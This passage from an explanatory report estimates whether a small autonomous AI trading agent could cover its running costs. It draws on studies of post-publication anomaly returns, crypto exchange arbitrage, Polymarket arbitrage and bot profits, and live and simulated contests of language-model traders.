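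The returns that remained were larger in shares that were volatile or hard to trade, so trading costs matter a great deal. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) measured these costs for 204 patterns. In the original samples, the average return was 68 bp a month before costs and 44 bp after paying the spread. The return after the spread fell to 9 bp after publication, and to 4 bp when data from before 2006 were also excluded. These figures do not subtract market impact or the fees for borrowing shares. Those fees average 10 to 20 bp a month, which would turn the 4 bp into a loss.

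With $10,000 on each side, 4 bp a month is $48 a year. Even the best methods of combining many patterns earned only about 20 bp a month after the spread, or $240 a year. At that rate, a trader would need about $152,000 on each side to cover the agent's annual cost of $3,650.

The newest figures, from Chen and Welch's July 2026 draft *What Useful Alphas?*, are no more encouraging. They cover about 200 patterns, with and without the smallest companies (those outside the top 90% of the market's total value). The table gives the median monthly return before costs.

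| Period | All companies | Without the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 bp | 26 bp |
| After 2005 | 19 bp | 7 bp |

Chen and Welch then asked whether the best surviving patterns were any better than the rest. A pattern's t-statistic is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. If every pattern were worthless, luck alone would give the t-statistics a variance of about 1. The actual variance after 2005, excluding the smallest companies, was 1.09, so luck could account for about 92% of it. They reduced every return by that proportion, which cut the best pattern from 66 bp a month to 6 bp. This calculation assumes that the typical pattern earns nothing. Shrinking the returns toward their average instead of toward zero would leave the best pattern at 13 bp, as they acknowledge.

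A trader also has to decide how much money to put into a pattern before knowing how well it will do. *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* (Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden, 2025) covers 177 patterns with data up to 2023. An investor who chose the best mix of each pattern and the market with hindsight would have earned a clearly positive alpha after publication. When the mix was chosen using only data from before publication, the average alpha was close to zero. Combining many patterns worked better, but that result leaves out trading costs, which took most of the profit from Chen and Velikov's combinations.

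Some earlier results were more favorable. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015) found that most strategies based on these patterns stayed profitable after costs if they replaced less than half of their holdings each month. Setting a stricter test for buying a share than for keeping it helped. Chen and Velikov attribute most of the difference between such results and their own to data from before 2006, when the patterns were much stronger.

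They also cite a more complicated model that earned 210 bp a month after costs between 1991 and 2014 when it could trade the smallest shares. This excellent return suggests that small shares were less accurately priced. But with $10,000 on each side, it comes to $2,520 a year, so the newcomer agent would still have lost money after its running costs.

The three recent studies all use the same public database of patterns, so their results are not fully independent. Still, anyone can check that database, and all three lead to the same conclusion, that an agent should not expect to earn a living from strategies it has read about in finance journals.

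### What these averages cannot show

The published patterns are a poor sample of the trades a newcomer agent would look for. McLean and Pontiff included only statistically significant patterns from peer-reviewed journals. Chen and Welch counted a pattern's return as zero in any month after 2005 when it had fewer than 20 shares on either side. A trade in one small company, or a few buyback offers a year, could not appear in either study. Professors also have little to gain from writing a paper about a trade worth $4,100 a year.

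One of McLean and Pontiff's results supports searching for unpublished trades. On average, 56 months passed between the end of a study's sample and its publication, and the pattern kept about three-quarters of its return during that time. A trader who had found it independently could have profited for years. However, most of those years were before trading became as automated as it is now, and Chen and Welch think cheaper and faster trading has since reduced returns even on unpublished patterns.

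An agent that finds a rare trade may never know whether it works. If an event happens 20 times a year, and each trade gains 1% on average with a standard deviation of 5%, the agent needs 100 trades, or five years, to distinguish the gain from luck at two standard errors. If the newcomer agent staked its whole account each time and had average luck, the trade would earn about 20% a year, but running costs would still empty the account after about four years, before it had made 100 trades.

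## Are crypto and prediction markets more open to a newcomer?

An agent that needs many quick trades to test a strategy may do better in crypto or prediction markets, which are open day and night and accept very small accounts. Anyone can create a wallet, an account on a blockchain, in seconds without a broker. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The best-known prediction markets are Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange.

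Data are also easier to get. As *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) points out, Polymarket broadcasts changes in its order book to any program that subscribes, and the blockchain records every trade publicly. Unlike many sportsbooks, Polymarket does not limit or ban customers for winning, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*.

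The newcomer agent can therefore start trading for almost nothing, but it still has to reach profitable trades before its competitors do.

### One trade between two exchanges

A centralised crypto exchange is a company that holds customers' coins and matches their orders on its own computers. A decentralised exchange is a program on a blockchain. It typically holds a pool of two coins and calculates the price from the amount of each, so the price changes only when somebody trades with the pool. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, trades take effect in batches called blocks, one every 12 seconds. If the price on a centralised exchange moves between blocks, the pool's price goes stale, like the quotes in the London races.

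A searcher is an operator of software that looks for profitable transactions on a blockchain and bids to have them placed first. It could profit from a stale pool in four steps:

1. The searcher spots a gap. A coin sells for $2,503 on the centralised exchange, while the pool offers 20 coins at an average of $2,500, including the pool's fee.
2. It sends an order for the 20 coins to a builder, a business that assembles the next block, and offers a tip for placing the order ahead of its rivals' orders.
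3. It waits for the block. If a rival's order comes first, the pool's price has already moved and the searcher gets nothing.
4. If its order succeeds, it hedges by selling 20 coins on the centralised exchange for $50,060.

Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) assume in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* that searchers hedge only after the purchase, because a searcher that sold first and then lost the auction would be left with an unwanted position. Waiting is also risky, because a $3 fall in the coin's price before the searcher sells would wipe out the whole gain.

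The searcher also needs money in both places, since moving coins between them takes too long. With $5,000 in each, the newcomer agent could buy only two coins. The table compares this agent with a large firm and with a second newcomer that has as much capital as the large firm. The large firm pays 1.725 bp to sell its coins, the lowest fee at the exchange Binance. Both newcomers pay 4.5 bp, as small customers did on Hyperliquid. The $1 network fee is illustrative.

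| | Large firm, 20 coins | Newcomer, 20 coins | Newcomer, 2 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the price gap | $60.00 | $60.00 | $6.00 |
| Fee for selling the coins | −$8.64 | −$22.53 | −$2.25 |
| Network fee | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Highest tip it can afford | $50.36 | $36.47 | $2.75 |

If two large firms see this gap, each has a reason to keep outbidding the other until the tip is close to $50, and the winner keeps almost nothing. If the large firm's only rival is the newcomer with 20 coins, a tip just above $36.47 is enough to win, and the firm keeps almost $14. The newcomer with two coins has no chance against either. In practice searchers usually can't see each other's bids, so the winner may pay more than it had to.

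Builders also compete, each offering a payment to the validator, the participant chosen at random to publish the next block. The validator normally accepts the highest offer. From August 2023 to March 2025, the three largest builders paid validators most of what they took in, about $826 million, and kept about $169 million. Those sums cover all the transactions in their blocks, not only this kind of trade.

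### Nineteen searchers

Wu and colleagues identified 7.2 million of these trades on Ethereum by 19 major searchers over the same 19 months. They could see the purchases on the blockchain but not the sales on centralised exchanges, so they estimated when each searcher usually sold. The searchers earned about $233.8 million before tips. Kayle and Shen are the researchers' nicknames for anonymous accounts.

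| Searcher | Revenue | Tips to builders | Kept | Median profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4m | $47.1m | $24.3m | $1.65 |
| SCP | $71.1m | $57.4m | $13.7m | $0.86 |
| Kayle | $28.3m | $16.0m | $12.3m | $1.15 |
| Shen | $18.1m | $6.3m | $11.8m | $3.77 |
| The other 15 | $44.9m | $16.9m | $28.0m | – |
| All 19 | $233.8m | $143.7m | $90.1m | – |

The searchers passed about 61% of their revenue to builders. They kept an estimated 3.7 bp of the $241.7 billion they traded. This estimate is probably too high because it leaves out the effect of their sales on prices and assumes that everyone pays Binance's lowest fee. A newcomer paying a fee of 4.5 bp would have had extra costs of about 2.8 bp, or three-quarters of the 3.7 bp margin.

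The top three earned 73% of the revenue over the whole period and around 90% by the first quarter of 2025. Wu and colleagues labelled 23 searchers but left four out of the profit estimates because they could not tell when those four sold their coins. Only 11 of the 23 were still active by early 2025. The figures end in March 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for later months.

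Smaller searchers tended to trade less popular coins, usually less than $5,000 at a time, and typically earned 20 to 120 bp before tips. The largest searchers, which often traded more than $10,000 at a time in popular coins, earned less than 10 bp. Trades of $5,000 would suit the newcomer agent. The searcher with the lowest volume of the 19 kept an estimated $200,700, but it was one of the successful ones. The 23 labelled searchers did about 99% of the trading. If all the others earned the average margin on the remaining 1%, they shared about $2.5 million of revenue in 19 months, before tips.

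### Private orders and nearby servers

Searchers send their orders privately to builders, because a rival could see an order on the public waiting list and bid for the same trade. A newcomer can also send orders privately. Searchers that spread their orders among several builders typically kept 30% to 70% of their revenue on a trade, while most of those tied to one builder kept 20% to 40%.

The largest searchers nevertheless had close ties to builders. SCP is affiliated with the builder beaverbuild, and Wintermute with the builder rsync. In blocks from their own builders, SCP and Wintermute passed on nearly 90% of their revenue as tips. Those tips help the builder win the auction for the block. The combined business keeps whatever the builder doesn't pay to the validator, while a newcomer without its own builder loses the full tip.

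Kayle's rise suggests that a builder's support can make a searcher successful. Kayle was fairly small until about June 2024, when it began to grow quickly alongside a builder called Titan. Over the next four months, Titan's daily share of blocks and the share of trading that Kayle placed in them tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.74. Wu and colleagues infer that the two had an exclusive arrangement, but they could not see any contract or private rebate, and each side's growth could have helped the other. Titan also seems to have had exclusive access to orders from Banana Gun, a trading service on the messaging app Telegram, which gave it an advantage similar to a stock wholesaler's.

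The location of a searcher's server matters, though less than in a share race. Many crypto exchanges run on public clouds, so an agent can rent a server near one for a few dollars a day. A new price takes at least 55 milliseconds to travel 11,000 km through fibre. Blocks are 12 seconds apart, but this delay still matters because the best bid depends on the latest price, which can move quickly just before a block closes. A searcher that owns a builder can also wait longer before committing to a bid. Distance therefore hurts most in volatile periods, when there is the most trading of this kind.

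### Contracts that must add up to a dollar

Prediction markets allow arbitrage within a single exchange, when a trader can buy a set of contracts for less than their guaranteed combined payout. Suppose a football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, and the three contracts cost 45, 32 and 20 cents. Exactly one will pay $1. A trader who buys 100 of each pays $97 and receives $100 whatever the result.

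Fees can take much of the gain. In 2026 Polymarket charged takers on its main exchange

number of contracts × rate × p × (1 − p),

where p is the price in dollars and the rate was 0.03 for sports. The three purchases would cost $1.88 in fees, leaving $1.12 of the $3. Polymarket also has a separate American exchange, whose fee was only 10 bp according to a copy of Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* from April. There, the same trade would cost about 10 cents. In either case, the trader has to buy all three contracts. If the away-win contract rises to 24 cents after the trader has bought the other two, the full set costs $1.01 and no longer makes a profit.

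The same logic can apply across markets. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate loses a state costs 40 cents. In a separate market on the candidate's margin of victory, a contract on a win by less than five points costs 30 cents, and one on a larger win costs 25 cents. The three contracts together cost 95 cents, and one of them must pay $1, provided the rules of the two markets treat unusual results the same way.

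A language model can look for such links by reading the contracts' terms. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) had a fairly small open model from DeepSeek check 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 American election. It judged 1,576 pairs to be dependent, an automatic test reduced these to 374, and a manual check left 13. The model was useful for narrowing the search, but trading on its answers unchecked would have been dangerous. Traders had made only about $95,000 in total from the 13 pairs.

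### $40 million or $300,000?

Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made $39.6 million from all forms of arbitrage in Polymarket contracts that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. Around $29 million came from contracts on different outcomes of the same event, and $10.6 million from the "yes" and "no" sides of a single contract. The most successful account made $2.01 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each. The top ten accounts made $8.2 million, about 21% of the total, at an average of $300 a transaction. These profits were much less concentrated than the searchers' revenue.

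But the $39.6 million includes trades that were not risk-free. The researchers grouped all of a trader's purchases within about an hour. Suppose a market maker bids 49 cents each for "yes" and "no", and other traders fill the two bids 40 minutes apart. The market maker has paid 98 cents for contracts that together pay $1, which the method counts as arbitrage. But the market maker is exposed to a change in the odds for those 40 minutes, and it earns its 2 cents much as any market maker earns the spread.

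Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used a stricter test in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*. They excluded the $10.6 million category because on Polymarket an offer to sell "yes" at 60 cents is also a bid for "no" at 40 cents. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two sides, which they attributed to errors in the data feed. They counted other arbitrage only if a trader assembled a complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or bought contracts and converted them within about ten seconds.

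Polymarket's converter lets a trader exchange certain "no" contracts for cash and "yes" contracts before the event is over. In the football example, two of the three "no" contracts must pay out, so the full set is worth $2. A trader who buys it for $1.97 can convert it at once and reuse the money. With a cheap set of "yes" contracts, the trader has to wait for the result.

For the same 12 months, the stricter test gives $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier estimate. It probably misses some real arbitrage by slower traders, but it is the better guide to how much money was available without risk. Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million over their whole study, which covered events listed up to the end of 2025. Ten accounts made about three-quarters of the profit from conversions.

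The typical gain also shrank. The median conversion earned about $1 until July 2024, around 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. At 8 cents, the newcomer agent would need 125 conversions a day to cover its $10 daily running costs. Gebele and colleagues think more competition is a likely cause, though changes in the markets may have contributed.

How long a gap lasted depended partly on whether a trader could get the money out without waiting. In samples from April and May 2026, gaps that the converter could exploit appeared only 36 times, while gaps that required a wait appeared 2,098 times. Among gaps whose start and end were both observed, the median lasted 8 seconds where conversion was possible and 16 seconds where it was not, but the 8-second figure rests on only five cases. More than half of all timed gaps lasted at least 50 minutes. An agent would have had plenty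 of time to find those, but a profit of 1 cent on 99 cents locked up for six months is only about 2% a year.

### What automated accounts earn

Automated accounts have made much more from ordinary trading on Polymarket than from arbitrage. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino examined every account active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded, or made at least 1,000 trades in total. Bots made a combined $131 million, and all other accounts together lost the same amount.

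Most bots still lost money. The gains went mainly to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each. Bots were about 5% of the roughly two million accounts, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Fewer than one bot in a hundred therefore made that much. These proportions are approximate because one trader may own several accounts.

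Joshua Della Vedova, the finance professor whose definition of a bot the journalists used, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots but paid worse prices. A trader who buys at 80 cents and wins 75% of the time loses an average of 5 cents a contract, while one who buys at 45 cents and wins half the time makes 5 cents. A better forecast is therefore worth little to an agent that arrives after the price has moved.

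*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, reached similar conclusions from 588 million Polymarket trades. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted offers that others had posted. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that the top 1% of accounts that posted offers supplied 84.1% of the volume.

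Nobody can tell from the blockchain whether the winners are trading firms or individuals who started with few resources. Pat Akey told Silverman and colleagues that profitable traders tend to have a clear strategy and money they can leave on the exchange. That description fits a well-funded specialist better than a newcomer with $10,000, but it does not rule out small traders.

Kalshi does not publish comparable records. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most of Kalshi's customers trade against professionals. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi has its own trading arm and tries to attract quantitative firms and hedge funds as market makers. Regulators are examining such in-house trading arms, as Yang reports in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction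 Markets' Trading Arms*.

### Rules aimed at fast traders

Polymarket offers contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise over the next 15 minutes. Bots used to watch for moments when these contracts' prices lagged the price of bitcoin on large exchanges. If bitcoin jumps and the true probability of a rise goes from 50% to 55% while someone is still offering the contract at 50 cents, a trader who buys it quickly gains 5 cents on average.

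In January 2026 Polymarket introduced a taker fee on these contracts to discourage the practice, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*. At the later crypto rate of 0.07, the fee on a 50-cent contract is 1.75 cents. The taker in the example would still keep 3.25 cents, but a jump of less than 1.75 percentage points would no longer be profitable to trade on. The fees brought in $24 million in three months, according to Dune, a blockchain data company. Polymarket returned part of the money to market makers.

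The fee also hurts slow takers. On a 50-cent contract it equals 350 basis points of the price, whereas buying a $100 share with a one-cent spread costs about half a basis point. Polymarket extended taker fees to nine categories at the end of March, according to Value the Markets' *Polymarket Launches Referral Program and Updates Fee Structure*. Polymarket kept contracts on geopolitics free of these fees.

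In February, traders noticed that Polymarket had removed a half-second delay on takers' orders in crypto contracts, as Protos reports in *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants*. The delay had given a market maker whose messages took 50 milliseconds to reach Polymarket time to cancel a stale offer, so even a newcomer could post offers fairly safely. Without the delay, the fastest taker can accept a stale offer before the market maker cancels it. One trader called latency "the only moat" left. Polymarket didn't announce the change, so the evidence for it comes from traders.

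Polymarket's fees have also become more like those of older exchanges. It used to divide rebates among market makers each day based on how much of their posted volume other traders took. Polymarket scheduled a move to volume tiers for 20 November 2026, according to its documentation. If the tiers work as they do on stock exchanges, large market makers will earn more per trade than small ones.

### Where small traders still have a chance

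In the study of 588 million trades, market makers did especially well in sports, while winnings in some categories, such as weather, were more evenly spread. An agent can download weather forecasts for free and doesn't need a fast connection to compare tomorrow's forecast with a contract's price. However, evenly spread winnings could also mean that nobody makes very much.

Some individuals seem to have succeeded by paying close attention to unusual questions. In KIOS's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026), Logan Sudeith, a 25-year-old former risk analyst, said he made $100,000 in one month. His gains included $40,236 on *Time* magazine's person of the year. He also bets on which phrases Donald Trump will use, in markets that may be too small to interest a large firm. But he reported his own profits, worked about 100 hours a week, and came to a journalist's attention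 because he had done well.

An agent could also use the public records to copy successful traders, but it would buy after them. If a skilled trader pays 30 cents for a contract worth 32 and pushes the price up to 32, the copier gains nothing. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) found that the results of copying depended on the copied trader's skill, but also on trading costs, the size of each bet and whether a few large payouts dominated. Its test covered only twelve days, from 13 to 24 October 2026, which is too short to show whether copying works.

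The best reason for optimism is that most large trading firms had not committed to prediction markets by mid-2026. Jump and Susquehanna were dabbling, but most others were holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal doubts (Baird-Remba, 2026, *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?*). The president of Citadel Securities said in Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* that his firm was intrigued but would stay away if it had to trade against insiders. A newcomer agent that posts offers faces the same insiders with far less money to absorb the losses. It would be safer forecasting things that nobody knows in advance, such as the weather, though that opportunity may last only until the large firms arrive.

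## What have language-model agents earned with ordinary market access?

Researchers and start-ups have been giving trading accounts to language models since at least the autumn of 2025. Most of the accounts have lost money, even before subtracting the cost of the model. A few have made enough to cover a newcomer agent's running costs, but only over periods of weeks or months.

### Public contests

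The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, the best known of these trials. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded crypto with $10,000 of real money. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 each lost between 42% and 59%. Together the six accounts lost about 30%.

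Nof1 then had eight models trade American technology shares for two weeks, in four contests with different instructions. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg article. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said in ForkLog (2025) that the winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests. If both counts are right, the other seven models had 2 profitable results out of 28.

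Grok's 12% return would have paid the newcomer agent's running costs for four months, but it is weak evidence of skill. Suppose eight traders with no skill each hold a portfolio with an annual volatility of 40%, which is plausible for a few technology shares. Over two weeks, their returns would have a standard deviation of about 8%, and the best of the eight would be up about 11% on average, before trading costs. Winning all four contests adds less evidence than it seems to, because the contests covered the same kind of shares over the same two weeks.

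Agents did no better in prediction markets at first. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 of real money each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They lost 16.0% to 30.8%, with an average loss of 22.6%. Models that did more research did not get better results.

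The same six models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February and lost only 1.1% on average. They could search the whole exchange there, whereas on Kalshi they were limited to a fixed list of 29 series of contracts. That freedom may have helped, which would be encouraging for an agent that looks for neglected markets. But the Polymarket accounts ran for only half as long as the Kalshi ones, and the trial ended before Polymarket widened its taker fees.

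Several models made money in a Hong Kong trial described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index for six weeks. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, and GPT-5.4 nearly broke even. The school calls this live trading but does not say whether the money was real. It also warns that results from six weeks in one set of market conditions do not measure long-term ability.

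### Two profitable paper accounts

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier models make simulated trades in six cryptocurrencies and seventeen US stocks for 30 days from 13 April 2026. Among the accounts that had to follow a set of trading rules, DeepSeek-V3.2's gained the most, at 5.8%. Market movement could account for much of a gain that size in one month.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer record. Its paper account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, although the account also had a larger fall along the way. The system's fixed fallback rules, not language models, made the decisions behind that return, and the account favored shares that had recently risen. When Jia and colleagues replayed the period with the language models included, the portfolio again beat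 the fund, but a replay of past months is much weaker evidence than a live account.

The table scales the results to the newcomer agent's $10,000 and subtracts its running costs of $10 a day.

| Trial | Days | Best account | Average account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, crypto | 16 | +$2,071 | −$3,110 |
| Alpha Arena, shares | 14 | +$1,060 | about −$3,500 |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 | −$2,170 | −$2,830 |
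| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | 29 | – | −$400 |
| Hong Kong, currencies | 42 | +$570 | – |
| LiveMACE, accounts with trading rules | 30 | +$277 | – |
| Jia and colleagues | 170 | +$1,750 | (one account) |

For the accounts that traded badly, running costs were much smaller than trading losses. The average Kalshi account lost $2,260 by trading and would have spent $570 on running costs. Running costs matter more for the accounts that made money, because their lead over an index fund can be small. Over the same 170 days as Jia and colleagues' account, $10,000 in the S&P 500 fund would have made $1,440, only $310 less than the account, with almost no running costs.

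The typical result is a better guide than the winner's, because an owner has to choose a model before the contest starts. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor.

Public contests could also miss the best agents, because anyone with a profitable strategy has a good reason to keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, had not seen a trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects that when one works, "you will not hear about it for a while".

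### Thousands of agents on two crypto exchanges

The largest record comes from the DX Research Group, which studied systems it runs itself. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report that neither of their two groups of agents had any ability to predict prices. This finding is more credible because the researchers would presumably have preferred a better result.

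The first group traded on Base, a blockchain, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and in each one an agent bought and sold 12 memecoins, coins that began as jokes and have little use except speculation. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. The median account ended with 49% of its money, but users withdrew 92% of the total they had deposited, so the larger accounts probably did much better than the typical one.

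The system charged 2.3% on every coin swap, so a price had to rise by nearly 5% before a round trip broke even. Hardly any short-term strategy could profit with fees that high, so the losses on Base are poor evidence about the agents' judgement.

The Base accounts are better evidence of how copies of one model crowd into the same trade. All of them used the same open model, Qwen3-235B, though settings and instructions differed from owner to owner. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts (45%) bought the same coin within an hour. Some overlap was inevitable with only 12 coins on offer, but it didn't have to be this large. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks.

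The second group traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June to August 2026, mostly with $10,000 of paper money per account and live prices. The fees were far lower, at about 5.5 bp a side for most of the period. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with 1,961 retail traders on the same exchange:

| | Agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per round trip | −9.4 bp | +0.2 bp |
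| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |

The first two rows cover only four days in August and 353 round trips by the agents. Trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, so the gap of nine percentage points is less certain than it looks. The sample of retail traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may overrepresent successful traders.

From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $217,000, including a standard fee of 5.5 basis points on each side of a trade. Without fees they would have lost $148,000, so about two-thirds of the loss came from the trades themselves. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulation filled every order at the current market price and left out funding, the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to one another.

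### How the Hyperliquid agents lost money

Much of the agents' losses came from borrowing. Their median leverage was five times the money they put into a position, both for calm contracts and for contracts whose prices moved almost six times as much. At that leverage, a 20% fall wipes out the trader's stake, and the exchange closes the position before that happens. The exchange closed only 205 of 6,400 positions this way, but they accounted for 74% of the gross losses.

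Some prompts told the agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position, but this did not help. Agents that stated the figure chose the same position sizes as before, and the exchange closed their positions more often than those of agents that didn't state it.

Barton and colleagues recalculated the results as if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 39 bp per position, mainly by preventing the worst losses. Even under the best of the 16 exit rules they tried, positions still lost an average of 9.5 bp because the entries were no better than chance.

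Positions that lasted more than a day had a median return of +0.23%, while those that lasted less than an hour had a median return of -0.15%. This difference is only limited evidence in favor of slow trading, because how long a position lasts depends partly on its return. An agent whose position loses money at once is likely to close it early.

### Were the agents picking good shares?

Researchers can't rerun a live market to check whether a winner was lucky, so Wang (2026) built a backtest called rta-bench-1 for *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. It replays past prices and shows the agent each headline only after the minute it was published. The agent could change its portfolio at every fifth market close, holding up to 10 stocks chosen from 56 large American companies.

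Wang tested six small or mid-size models, from the open Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 91 runs. The runs covered the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. In the 2026 period the S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. A simple rule that bought shares in a rising trend gained 19.0%. This makes it more plausible that Jia and colleagues' account could beat the market that year without help from a language model.

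No run had a statistically significant alpha. The typical standard error for a single run was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha of 10% could easily have gone undetected. But the newcomer agent needs 36.5% a year, and an alpha near that would have been clearly detectable. Averaged over all 91 runs, alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Wang also compared each purchase and sale with the same trade in a random company from the same sector. The agents' runs averaged the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from trading without skill. The shares the agents sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five days.

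The models tended to buy companies with good news. In further tests with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies, and neither change made a measurable difference to returns.

The agents often traded many hours after a headline, so Wang also estimated what a faster agent would have earned in 2026. In this calculation, the agent bought or shorted shares of ten companies that were often in the news about an hour after each headline and held the position until the next day's close. The average gain after costs, relative to the S&P 500 fund, was 41 bp for earnings news and 17 bp for other news, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

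The 17 bp gain, if it is real, would earn $17 on a $10,000 trade, a little more than the $14.60 the newcomer agent needs each trading day. The data are too noisy to show whether the gain exists, and they cover only large companies. Wang's minute-by-minute prices did not show a reliable gain from trading sooner either, but they covered only one earnings season.

### Profits that were timestamp errors

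An agent that tests its own strategies can find profits that aren't real. Barton and colleagues retracted three of their earlier findings, including a "lag edge" in some of Hyperliquid's contracts that turned out to be a timestamp error. If a program records one exchange's prices a minute late, that exchange will seem to follow every other exchange by a minute, and a backtest will show a profit on every large move.

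Wang measured the effect of a similar error on a strategy that bought shares for a day after a company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and shorted them after a miss or a cut. The strategy earned 32.0 bp a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date and traded from one close to the next. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the backtest was using news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the strategy lost 6.7 bp a trade.

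An error of nearly 39 bp is more than twice the 14.6 bp the newcomer agent has to earn in a day. A few weeks of paper trading with live prices would cost the agent only its running expenses and could catch some of these mistakes before it risks money.

### Did stronger models do better?

The trading results show little sign that more capable models trade better. In Hong Kong, the relatively cheap Qwen3.5 Plus beat Claude Opus 4.6, which lost money, and models that excelled at reasoning or programming did not necessarily trade well. GPT-5 came last in Alpha Arena's first season, but its successor, GPT-5.1, came second in the share contests. Such reversals are to be expected in short trials whose results depend heavily on luck.

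Even in longer trials, models are hard to rank. In rta-bench-1, Llama 3.2 3B, by far the least capable model, had the highest average alpha in 2020 and 2022 and the lowest in 2026. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

Barton and colleagues made the most direct comparison in June 2026. They gave three models, including Claude Fable 5 and the much cheaper Qwen3.7 Plus, the same 416 situations from their Hyperliquid records and measured how far each choice fell short of the best result available. The models tied, with average shortfalls between 263 and 264 bp. However, they had to decide from a fixed snapshot of information, so a stronger model could not look for something better.

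*The Price of Thought* (2026) varied how much models from three families reasoned before ranking the same 100 American shares on 241 trading days in 2024. More reasoning changed which shares the models chose but did not consistently improve the results.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested language-model agents live on shares and crypto, and found that the framework around the model explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model did.

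Newer models have not done noticeably better at betting on events. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model made forecasts without seeing the market's price, and a fixed rule turned them into bets. Bets sold at the next checkpoint lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar staked. Bets held until the outcome lost 4 to 6 cents, but the margin of error was more than 20 cents, so the true result could be a profit.

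Language models may be getting better at a narrower task, predicting the direction of companies' earnings estimates. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Doug Clinton, who runs the firm and a fund that relies on the models, says they tend to improve with every release. The test does not measure trading profits.

### Does the model pay for itself?

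A trading agent's model is worth its cost only if it adds more profit than its calls cost. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives a simple formula for the yearly bill:

trading days × decisions per day × cost per decision.

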